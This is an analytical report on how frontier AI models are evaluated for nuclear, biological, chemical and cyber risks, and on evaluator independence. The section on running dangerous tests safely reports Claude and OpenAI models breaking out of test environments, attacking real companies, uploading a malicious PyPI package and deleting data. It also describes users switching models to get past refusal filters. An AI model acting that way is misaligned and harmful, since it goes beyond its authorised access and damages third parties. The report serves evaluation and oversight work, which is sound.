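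In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top-secret environment. A pilot programme that ran until February 2025 also let the NNSA test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, and Firstpost attributed this to the nature of the work.

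After a year of testing, the two sides began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmless and worrying ones. According to Anthropic, the NNSA listed signs that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, which turned it into a classifier.

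The NNSA and Anthropic could not show each other everything, because the NNSA had secrets to protect and Anthropic had to protect its users' private conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones. It ran the classifier on these and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

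In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. The absence of false alarms is less reassuring than it sounds. If there were no false alarms, every error was a miss, so the share h of weapons prompts in the test set follows from

0.052 × h = 0.038

This makes h, the harmful share of the prompts, about 73%. If the set contained 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 3.7% could plausibly classify all 80 correctly. Real conversations on nuclear subjects are nearly all harmless. If one in 1,000 were about building a weapon, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

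Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to talk about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged test prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

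A classifier is a safeguard, but capability evaluations raise the same problem of sharing secrets. The NNSA solved it by keeping the secrets and giving Anthropic a list of signs derived from them. However, Anthropic can't check whether the list is complete, so it is unlikely to notice if the NNSA left out an important sign.

Relying on the only qualified evaluator is also risky because a political dispute could end its tests. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military use (PBS, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, pointed out that the order could affect the nuclear work. No university or nonprofit could simply take over the nuclear tests, whereas several organisations could take over tests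 in biology.

### Biology without a clearance

Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how many evaluators need clearances. They argue that people can develop a large proportion of biological evaluations without one, such as tests of how well a model explains a method or helps troubleshoot an experiment, which are everyday laboratory skills. The virology test and the Active Site trial support this view, since both measured abilities relevant to making a virus and their creators published the results.

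Qualified people are scarcer than classified information in this field. Thurnherr and colleagues wrote that few people are proficient in developing biosecurity evaluations. The same few organisations keep appearing in published work, which suggests that this had not changed much by 2026.

They argue, however, that tests of whether a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon might need classified information, and that government weapons experts could contribute their knowledge without creating a security risk. This is reasonable for known weapons, because an evaluator with access to intelligence could compare a model's plan with what a state programme had tried. The argument is weaker for novel weapons, because classified files can't show whether a plan would work if nobody has built that kind of weapon.

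### Chemistry and DualChem

Chemistry is closer to biology than to nuclear weapons in how much evaluators need classified information. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a benchmark covering 12 disciplines, lists several earlier benchmarks that test models on hazardous science, including ChemSafetyBench. Researchers built some of these around regulated substances, without using secret material. *SciHazard* criticizes the earlier tests for mostly measuring recall of facts rather than help with realistic misuse.

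The human uplift studies compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) focus mainly on biology, and Anthropic groups chemical and biological weapons together in its threat models. A commenter in the forum discussion *It's time we took chem out of chem-bio* gives a good reason to separate them: chemicals don't multiply as pathogens do. An evaluator of chemical risk therefore needs to understand large-scale production, which a virologist may know nothing about.

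DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions, is the best recent example of a government and a private company combining their expertise (Sehwag, 2026, *Introducing DualChem*). Scale AI signed a research agreement in February 2025 with the body now called CAISSI. Specialists from CAISSI and elsewhere in the US government advised on the benchmark's scope and question categories. Chemistry experts, most of them with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and PhD-level experts reviewed them. The questions cover areas such as molecular design, synthesis, purification and validation, and are worded like ordinary requests, without openly malicious framing.

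Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. In Scale's uplift test, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% by themselves and about 48% with a model's help.

This gain of 16 percentage points is below the lower danger threshold of 25 points that Raman and colleagues propose, although answering questions is not the same as completing a stage of an attack. The participants did one and a half times as well with a model as without one, compared with about four times as well in Scale's biology study. The chemistry participants already knew the subject, so they had less to gain. But the best models scored well above the participants who had a model's help, which suggests that a more skilled user, or one with a better model, might have gained more.

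DualChem also tested how well models judge potential misuse. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and then answered it anyway. Their ratings of how severe the misuse could be matched the experts' only weakly. Evaluators therefore still need chemists, rather than another model, to decide which chemistry answers are dangerous.

The government specialists helped decide what to ask about, which is where secret knowledge is most useful. They could recommend a category of question without explaining which intelligence made it important, much as the NNSA could share its list of warning signs. But all the areas Sehwag names belong to laboratory chemistry. None covers mass-producing or dispersing an agent, which remains the main doubt about a chemical attack.

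Joint work can also be slow. Scale announced DualChem, the first benchmark from the agreement, 20 months after signing.

### What developers learn from usage records

Developers have a record of what people ask their models to do, which even governments lack. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), details the five cases behind its announcement about scientists using Claude. To Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence of potential biological weapons work on its own platform.

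The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that would affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. They appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers had set it up to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

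In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker models, which Anthropic judged to have provided limited help. A third user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins that could lead to either medicines or weapons.

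Headlines such as Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describe only part of what happened. Anthropic's filters blocked the chikungunya request and pushed the bird flu researcher onto weaker models. In the other three cases, Claude gave substantial help, and Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered them. The filters let most of the toxin research through because Anthropic had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons.

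These records could change what evaluators test, because the users were working scientists, some with state support, rather than novices, and they wanted help with planning, data analysis and writing. They also switched between models when one refused. An evaluation of a single developer's best model can't measure how much help a person could get by using several models.

Usage records have large gaps as evidence. They include only what the developer detects, and the chikungunya platform hid its requests by using a service that retains no data. The records also show little about what happens in the laboratory. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

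An intelligence agency might know what an institute really does but not what its staff ask an AI model, while the model's developer sees the questions but may have to guess their purpose. Sharing information would help both, and it would help evaluators design tests around realistic users. Without running the evaluation itself, the developer could give an outside evaluator a summary of how people misuse its models, with private details removed. The weakness of this arrangement is that the developer decides what goes into the summary.

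### Running dangerous tests safely

In 2026 several evaluators lost control of cyber capability tests. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in exercises, built by the same outside partner, in which the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

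Anthropic described the consequences in its September assessment. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped after identifying them as real.

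Other evaluators had similar problems. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. On 4 August UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the model had internet access by design in that test. The failures occurred at a private partner, a developer and a public body, so the type of organisation is a poor guide to whether it can run a dangerous test safely.

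Rare failures matter when evaluators run many tests. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, an evaluator doing 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one such failure. This estimate is rough because four of the six runs were repeats of the same exercise and the search missed some transcripts.

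Evaluators in high-stakes domains therefore also need to be able to contain their tests. They need to work out what a test could release, put a physical or technical barrier around it, and check that barrier before they start. Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not contain it. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Someone also has to watch the test and be able to stop it. These runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and the January incident went unnoticed until August.

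Containment requires different skills in different domains. A cyber evaluator has to contain a model's actions, while a nuclear evaluator mainly has to contain information. A laboratory trial could involve a dangerous living organism, a risk Active Site avoided by giving its participants harmless materials. An organisation with an excellent laboratory safety record may not know how to isolate a computer network.

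Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The company has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without those safeguards. These requirements are sensible, but they let the developer decide who is fit to test its own product. A public body could set the same requirements for all evaluators, including developers and itself.

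### Who may hold dangerous results

A test that finds a dangerous capability can produce dangerous material, such as a workable plan for a weapon or a transcript of a successful cyberattack. Publishing this material could help an attacker and can't be undone, but keeping it secret makes it harder for others to find mistakes in the evaluation.

Anthropic's review of its cyber incidents shows how much outside scrutiny can help. Its first search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, and the company noticed them only while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR. Anthropic had said in July that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It published the Mythos 5 transcript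 so that others could build on the analysis, and gave METR wide access to further transcripts and staff.

Open results in biology have allowed outsiders to find problems too. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) analysed benchmark data and found that many tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* compares the size and statistical methods of uplift studies since 2023. One of them, an Anthropic laboratory study from 2025, found no evidence of uplift, but it had only eight participants. A reader who knows that number will give the finding very little weight. Outsiders can't judge the NNSA's tests of Claude in this way, because they don't know how many tests there were or what the testers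 found.

Secrecy about the biological misuse cases creates a similar problem. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and the specific agents and techniques, explaining that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. This is a good reason, but without those details an independent toxicologist can't check whether the company interpreted the toxin research fairly.

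The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". The public has to accept a fully classified evaluation on the same kind of faith.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by separating the dangerous content from the description of the test. They can usually publish most of the information listed in the STREAM reporting standard without revealing any test questions. Anthropic published the nuclear classifier's error rates but not the NNSA's warning signs, and readers can work out from those rates alone that most of the test prompts were about weapons. Some summaries are still risky. For instance, an attacker who reads that a model is unusually good at one difficult step could learn which model to use and what to ask.

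A second team with the right clearances can check the content by grading the same answers independently. This is hardest to arrange for nuclear weapons, where few people are qualified and most of them work for the same government, so they may share blind spots. In biology, an evaluator could give the sensitive results to a public body and one outside group with relevant expertise.

Whoever receives the results must be able to protect them. A small biosecurity organisation might write better virology questions than any government laboratory but lack secure storage for a helpful-only model's most dangerous answers. It could write the questions and let a better-protected body run the test, provided its scientists could examine the answers on that body's premises.

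## Independence and conflicts of interest

An evaluator with enough access, the right expertise and a secure building may still report what suits somebody else. An evaluator is independent when nobody with a stake in the result selects it, pays it or directs its work. Very few evaluators of AI models meet all three conditions. A developer that tests its own model meets none. An outside group that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to start.

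### Developers and the evaluators who depend on them

A developer gains from a favourable result because it can then sell the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. But it also knows the model best, and it has a reason to test honestly because it would take much of the blame for a disaster. Developers have sometimes reached conclusions that cost them money. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI judged Astra's biology scores by the counting rule that made the model look more dangerous. These cases show that developers can be cautious, but not how often they are, because outsiders rarely hear when a company interprets a doubtful result in its own favour.

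A company would also suffer much less from a miss than society would, because it can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose again that a miss is 1,000 times as bad for society as a false alarm, so that a developer should restrict any model with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If the company would bear, say, 1% of the harm from a pandemic but the whole cost of a needless restriction, a miss is only 10 times as bad for it as a false alarm, and its threshold rises to about 9%. In the earlier example, a model that passed its test had a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. A company following its own interest would release that model even though society would want it held back, and it could do so while reporting its test results accurately.

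A firm that a developer hires may want the next contract. It can please the developer without lying, by accepting a generous rubric or by stopping its search for better prompts a little early. A contractor working for a government avoids this pressure but has a reason to please the government instead.

Evaluators that developers don't pay can still depend on them, because developers decide who gets access to their models. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units of model use that developers normally charge for. It also receives money from UK AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office.

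An evaluator in this position can still criticize a developer, even though it might be expected to go easy on them. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Three months after the review, Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. This is encouraging, but it is only one developer's response to one critical review.

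Donors can also have a stake. People who pay for research on AI risk generally think the risk is serious, and a nonprofit that kept finding no evidence of it might struggle to raise more money. This pressure favours false positives, so it opposes the pressure from developers, but it doesn't make anyone neutral.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence of how a conflict of interest affects an evaluator's reports comes from pollution audits of Indian factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

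Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a textile plant (the most common kind in the study) cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

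The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
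- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

Late in the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks on plants in the old system, without warning the auditors.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings that fell just under the legal limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
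| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for dust, while the back-checks found 59% over it. For all pollutants together, about 44% of the back-check readings were over the limit. Auditors must therefore have reported roughly two thirds of the violations as compliance. The same rough calculation gives about one in seven for the new system.

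In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported more truthfully when the plant had not chosen or paid it, so the improvement under the new system did not come only from using more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

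Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without back-checks, auditors who receive a generous flat fee could still take bribes, and without random assignment, auditors who face back-checks would still have a reason to be known as lenient. Duflo and colleagues also have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

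### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

In both fields, an evaluator who needs a client's approval has a reason to be lenient, but the circumstances differ in important ways.

In Gujarat, each pollutant had a numerical limit and a standard way to measure it, so a misleading auditor more or less had to invent a reading. An AI evaluator can choose among many defensible methods. On the same test, Astra scored either 63% or 90%, depending on which of OpenAI's two ways of counting refusals was used. A biased evaluator could pick whichever figure suited the client without inventing anything. This bias is harder to catch, though a reader can correct for it if the evaluator reports both figures.

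Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, which made it easy to assign auditors at random. But only a few outside groups can run good biological evaluations of AI models, and about a dozen developers have published frontier safety policies. Truthful reports also had consequences in Gujarat, where a strong regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study, whereas American AI developers bring their models to CAISI voluntarily.

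Nobody has run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, and the Gujarat figures are not an estimate of how often they mislead. They do show how much misreporting could undo. If a test misses a share m of dangerous models, and the evaluator passes off a share s of the dangerous ones it finds as safe, the overall miss rate is

m + (1 − m)s

With a cost ratio of 1,000, the highest tolerable miss rate was about 0.8%. A test that just met this limit would have an overall miss rate of about 15% if evaluators misreported as often as Gujarat's auditors did after the reform, and about 65% if they misreported as often as the auditors did before it. Even with a perfect test, the evaluator could misreport no more than about one dangerous model in 125, so in the most serious domains a developer can't make up for a compromised evaluator by paying for a better test.

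### Governments as interested parties

A public body doesn't need a developer's fees, but its own government may want a particular result. The government may want its country's companies to succeed, or a foreign rival's model to look dangerous. It may also want to use the capability itself. The National Security Agency, for example, reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos Preview (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*). A government in a dispute with the developer, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic in early 2026, may welcome a bad result.

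The clearest current concern is CAISSI. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described an administration plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters attributed the account to the news site The Information, which cited a White House official.

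A month later the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that the government could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. It said that President Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks, and that he would ensure "continued U.S. leadership" in the technology.

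The new reporting line weakens the third condition of independence, because the White House has openly stated an interest in American developers' success. This doesn't prove that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would find it hard to notice interference because CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Members of Congress began asking why in August.

CAISI is poorly placed to resist pressure from either side. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, and OpenAI, whose models it tests, has asked policymakers to give it more. It also lacks a permanent director. The government hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. According to Transformer, Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, was in line for the post until the Commerce Department changed its mind.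 Like Burns, many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that make them, which makes independence difficult.

UK AISI is better funded, but it is still part of the British government, which has its own interests, such as attracting AI companies or keeping on good terms with Washington.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study was not about weapons, but a developer could use the same arrangement for a weapons evaluation.

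According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment apart from free tokens. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

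METR was also able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

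The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could not tell from it whether that estimate was 1.2 or just below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

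METR controlled the methods and conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could reveal that material had been removed and whether a finding depended on it.

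Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. This concern is reasonable, because spreading the methods could increase the risk METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decided how much to remove. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment more than they ideally should.

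In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation and accepts the redactions if there was no other way to get a report. He argues that Congress should still subpoena the company to see the full version.

Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, and it relied on records that Anthropic had produced. An evaluator in that position can spot a difference between two documents, as METR did, but would have trouble noticing a document that the developer never mentioned.

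### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees to explain the records. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the firings. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents into the servers of Hugging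 Face, an online hub for AI models. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' open letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the fired researchers wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They warned that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak as freely as before.

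Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. If OpenAI's account is right, it was enforcing a confidentiality policy. Developers will admit fewer evaluators if they can't trust their own staff with secrets. But the firings could discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI had a good reason for them. Employees who don't know what they may discuss will probably say too little. A developer could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with the evaluator, before the work starts, on what staff may discuss and who decides doubtful cases.

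### Changing who chooses and who pays

Gujarat's reform suggests that developers should not choose their own evaluators. A public body could keep a list of qualified groups for each domain and appoint one to each model. The developer could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but could not pick the replacement. Under the White House's voluntary accord, developers will hire their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did before the reform.

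Having officials appoint the evaluator moves the conflict of interest to those officials. A White House that wanted a lenient evaluation could choose a lenient evaluator. A lottery or a fixed rotation would leave officials less room for favouritism, but it makes little difference in a field with only two or three qualified groups. It would work better in cybersecurity, where many firms have the skills, than in biology.

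Pooled fees would stop an evaluator's income from depending on one client's satisfaction. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay a fixed price for each evaluation whatever the result. The price has to cover proper work, which the old price in Gujarat often did not. By the earlier estimate, a laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success would cost about $6.2 million. Two such trials a year would cost more than CAISSI's budget, but only about $1 million each if split among the twelve developers that had published frontier safety policies by April.

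Someone other than the developers should run the fund. The Frontier Model Forum's contribution to the Active Site trial was pooled money in a sense, but the Forum is an industry body, and its members share an interest in results that don't lead to restrictions. In Gujarat, the money came from neither the plants nor the auditors.

Relying on donations, as METR does, is another way to avoid developers' fees, and it has worked well enough to produce critical reports. But donations probably can't pay for regular laboratory trials, and METR still uses free tokens, which a developer could withdraw. The fund could buy those tokens at the normal price.

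### Access on public terms and accreditation

A public body could also negotiate access on behalf of outside groups, so that each group doesn't have to win the developer's favour. It could agree standard terms on model versions, the length of the test and the right to publish. An evaluator would then risk less by publishing a critical report, because its next invitation would not depend on the company it had criticised.

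Such terms would have been useful in METR's case. The developer could still keep trade secrets out of the published report, but the public body would receive an unredacted copy and judge whether each redaction was necessary. Also sending a copy to a legislative committee would reduce the risk that a government suppresses the findings for its own reasons. The copies would be attractive targets for theft, so the recipients would need good security.

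A public body's powers limit how well it can negotiate access to models. Anthropic declined to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and a body that can't get access for itself is unlikely to get it for others. CAISI has more influence over American companies, but they still cooperate voluntarily.

An accrediting body would check an evaluator's skills, security and conflicts of interest, and could withdraw its approval after bad work. Accreditation is cheap and familiar, and it can keep out incompetent or careless groups, including those that can't contain a cyber test. But it does little about the incentives of the groups it lets in unless somebody also checks their results. Auditors in Gujarat already needed degrees in relevant subjects, regular recertification and a change of client every few years, and they still reported most violations as compliance.

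### Checking results when nobody is neutral

If no available evaluator is fully independent, an alternative is to make the evaluation verifiable, so that someone who did not build or run it can easily confirm that it works. The back-checks in Gujarat served this purpose.

Question benchmarks are well suited to checks by a second team. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 30% on SecureBio's virology test when the true score is 56%. A second team that put a random fifth of the 322 questions to the same model once would get the score right to within about 12 points either way. That is enough to expose the false report, but not one that understated the score by only five points. Running every question ten times, as SecureBio did for GPT-5.5, would expose both.

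The second team could repeat only a sample of the evaluations. If a public body secretly chose one in five to repeat, a developer that skewed ten results would have about an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This would deter developers only if a false report had serious consequences. The second team would also need the exact version of the model that the first team tested, and the developer controls that too, unless anyone can download the model.

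A rerun shows that the evaluator reported the result honestly, but not that the test was good. Anybody who repeated the first test of GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit software flaws would presumably have got the same misleading 5%. Only people who were free to try a better procedure discovered how much more the model could do. A developer can therefore run its own benchmarks if outsiders can repeat them, but somebody without a stake in the result needs the chance to write new questions and try harder prompts.

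An uplift trial is much harder to verify. Repeating the Active Site trial would cost around $1.9 million and take eight weeks, and the developer may have withdrawn the model by then. Failure to reproduce the original result would also be very weak evidence of bias. If models doubled novices' success rate, a trial of that size would detect the effect about 39% of the time, so two unbiased trials would disagree about 48% of the time (2 × 0.39 × 0.61).

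Checking how a trial is run costs less than repeating it. Verifiers could visit some sessions unannounced, regrade a random sample of the work and rerun the statistical analysis. Active Site's trial, with its blind grading and published code, would have done well under these checks. Rodriguez and colleagues corrected part of the original account from its notebooks, without recruiting any new participants.

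A developer that wants a reassuring result can get one without falsifying anything, by running a trial that is too small. A study with eight participants, like Anthropic's laboratory study in 2025, will usually find no significant uplift even when there is a good deal of it, and its records will pass every check. Anthropic may have kept the study small for ordinary practical reasons, but nobody could tell from the data whether it did. An independent party therefore has to approve the number of participants, the tasks and the danger threshold before an uplift trial starts. The developer or its contractor could then do much of the remaining work, with outsiders checking it.

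Secrecy removes most of this protection. Readers of METR's assessment can't repeat the analysis or see the evidence that mattered most, so they have to rely on METR's independence. The same is true of the NNSA's tests of Claude for nuclear risks, although the NNSA had no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

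## Rules for matching an evaluation to a body

Hardly any evaluator has all the access, expertise and independence a weapons test needs, so someone has to decide which shortcoming matters least. Two Oxford-led groups, with several authors in common, have proposed procedures for making that choice. Stein and colleagues based theirs on how governments audit other dangerous industries, and Thurnherr and colleagues on the features of the evaluation.

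### Nine auditing regimes

Stein and colleagues compared eight auditing regimes in the US and one in the EU. They chose sectors that governments treat as critical infrastructure and that innovate quickly, judging by patents, and took a typical product or security system from each. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the audit scored high on "criticality", which combines four things:

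- possible harm to third parties, which they took from the impact and likelihood ratings in the UK's National Risk Register
- uncertainty about the risk, which they estimated from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft
- the cost of checking a company's claims, which they judged by how invasive the tests are
- the sensitivity of the information, which they judged by how strictly government rules restrict access to it

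The table shows their ratings, with the regimes in order of how much of the auditing public bodies do.

| Regime | Harm | Uncertainty | Cost of checking | Sensitivity | Rank for public involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | High | Medium | Medium | High | 1 |
| Aircraft safety | Medium | Medium | High | High | 2 |
| Medical software | High | Medium | High | Low | 3 |
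| Large online platforms (EU) | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | 4 |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | Medium | Low | Low | High | 5 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | High | Low | Low | High | 6 |
| Radio devices | Low | Low | Medium | High | 7 |
| Company accounts | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | 8 |
| Risk ratings of securities | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | 9 |
| Advanced AI | Low to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Low to high | Not ranked |

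Aircraft and radio devices make the clearest contrast. For aircraft, public bodies help to develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it, and the checks include site inspections and experiments in real conditions. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 staff doing this work at the US aviation regulator. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies use the equivalent of about eight full-time staff to oversee them. Private auditors do this work because there are too many kinds of device for officials to test each one, and a faulty device does relatively little harm.

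The pattern across all nine is fairly strong. With low scored as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the average of the four ratings has a rank correlation of about 0.9 with public involvement (1 would mean the two orders were identical). But at least one rating looks wrong. Stein and colleagues rated the possible harm from medical software as high, based on an accident with "limited" impact and a likelihood of 1% to 5%, but rated online platforms as low based on an event with the same impact and likelihood. Changing medical software to low reduces the correlation to about 0.8.

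Some of the measures are also doubtful. A long set of standards counts towards uncertainty, although it could mean that engineers understand the field well. Radio devices are rated highly sensitive because of export controls, although the main text describes the audit information as less sensitive. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary and depend on the cases they chose.

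The nine case studies do not measure whether any of the regimes work. They rest on the assumption that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths match the demands of the audit. Nine cases are also too few to separate the effect of criticality from that of each industry's political history. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence about what makes an audit honest.

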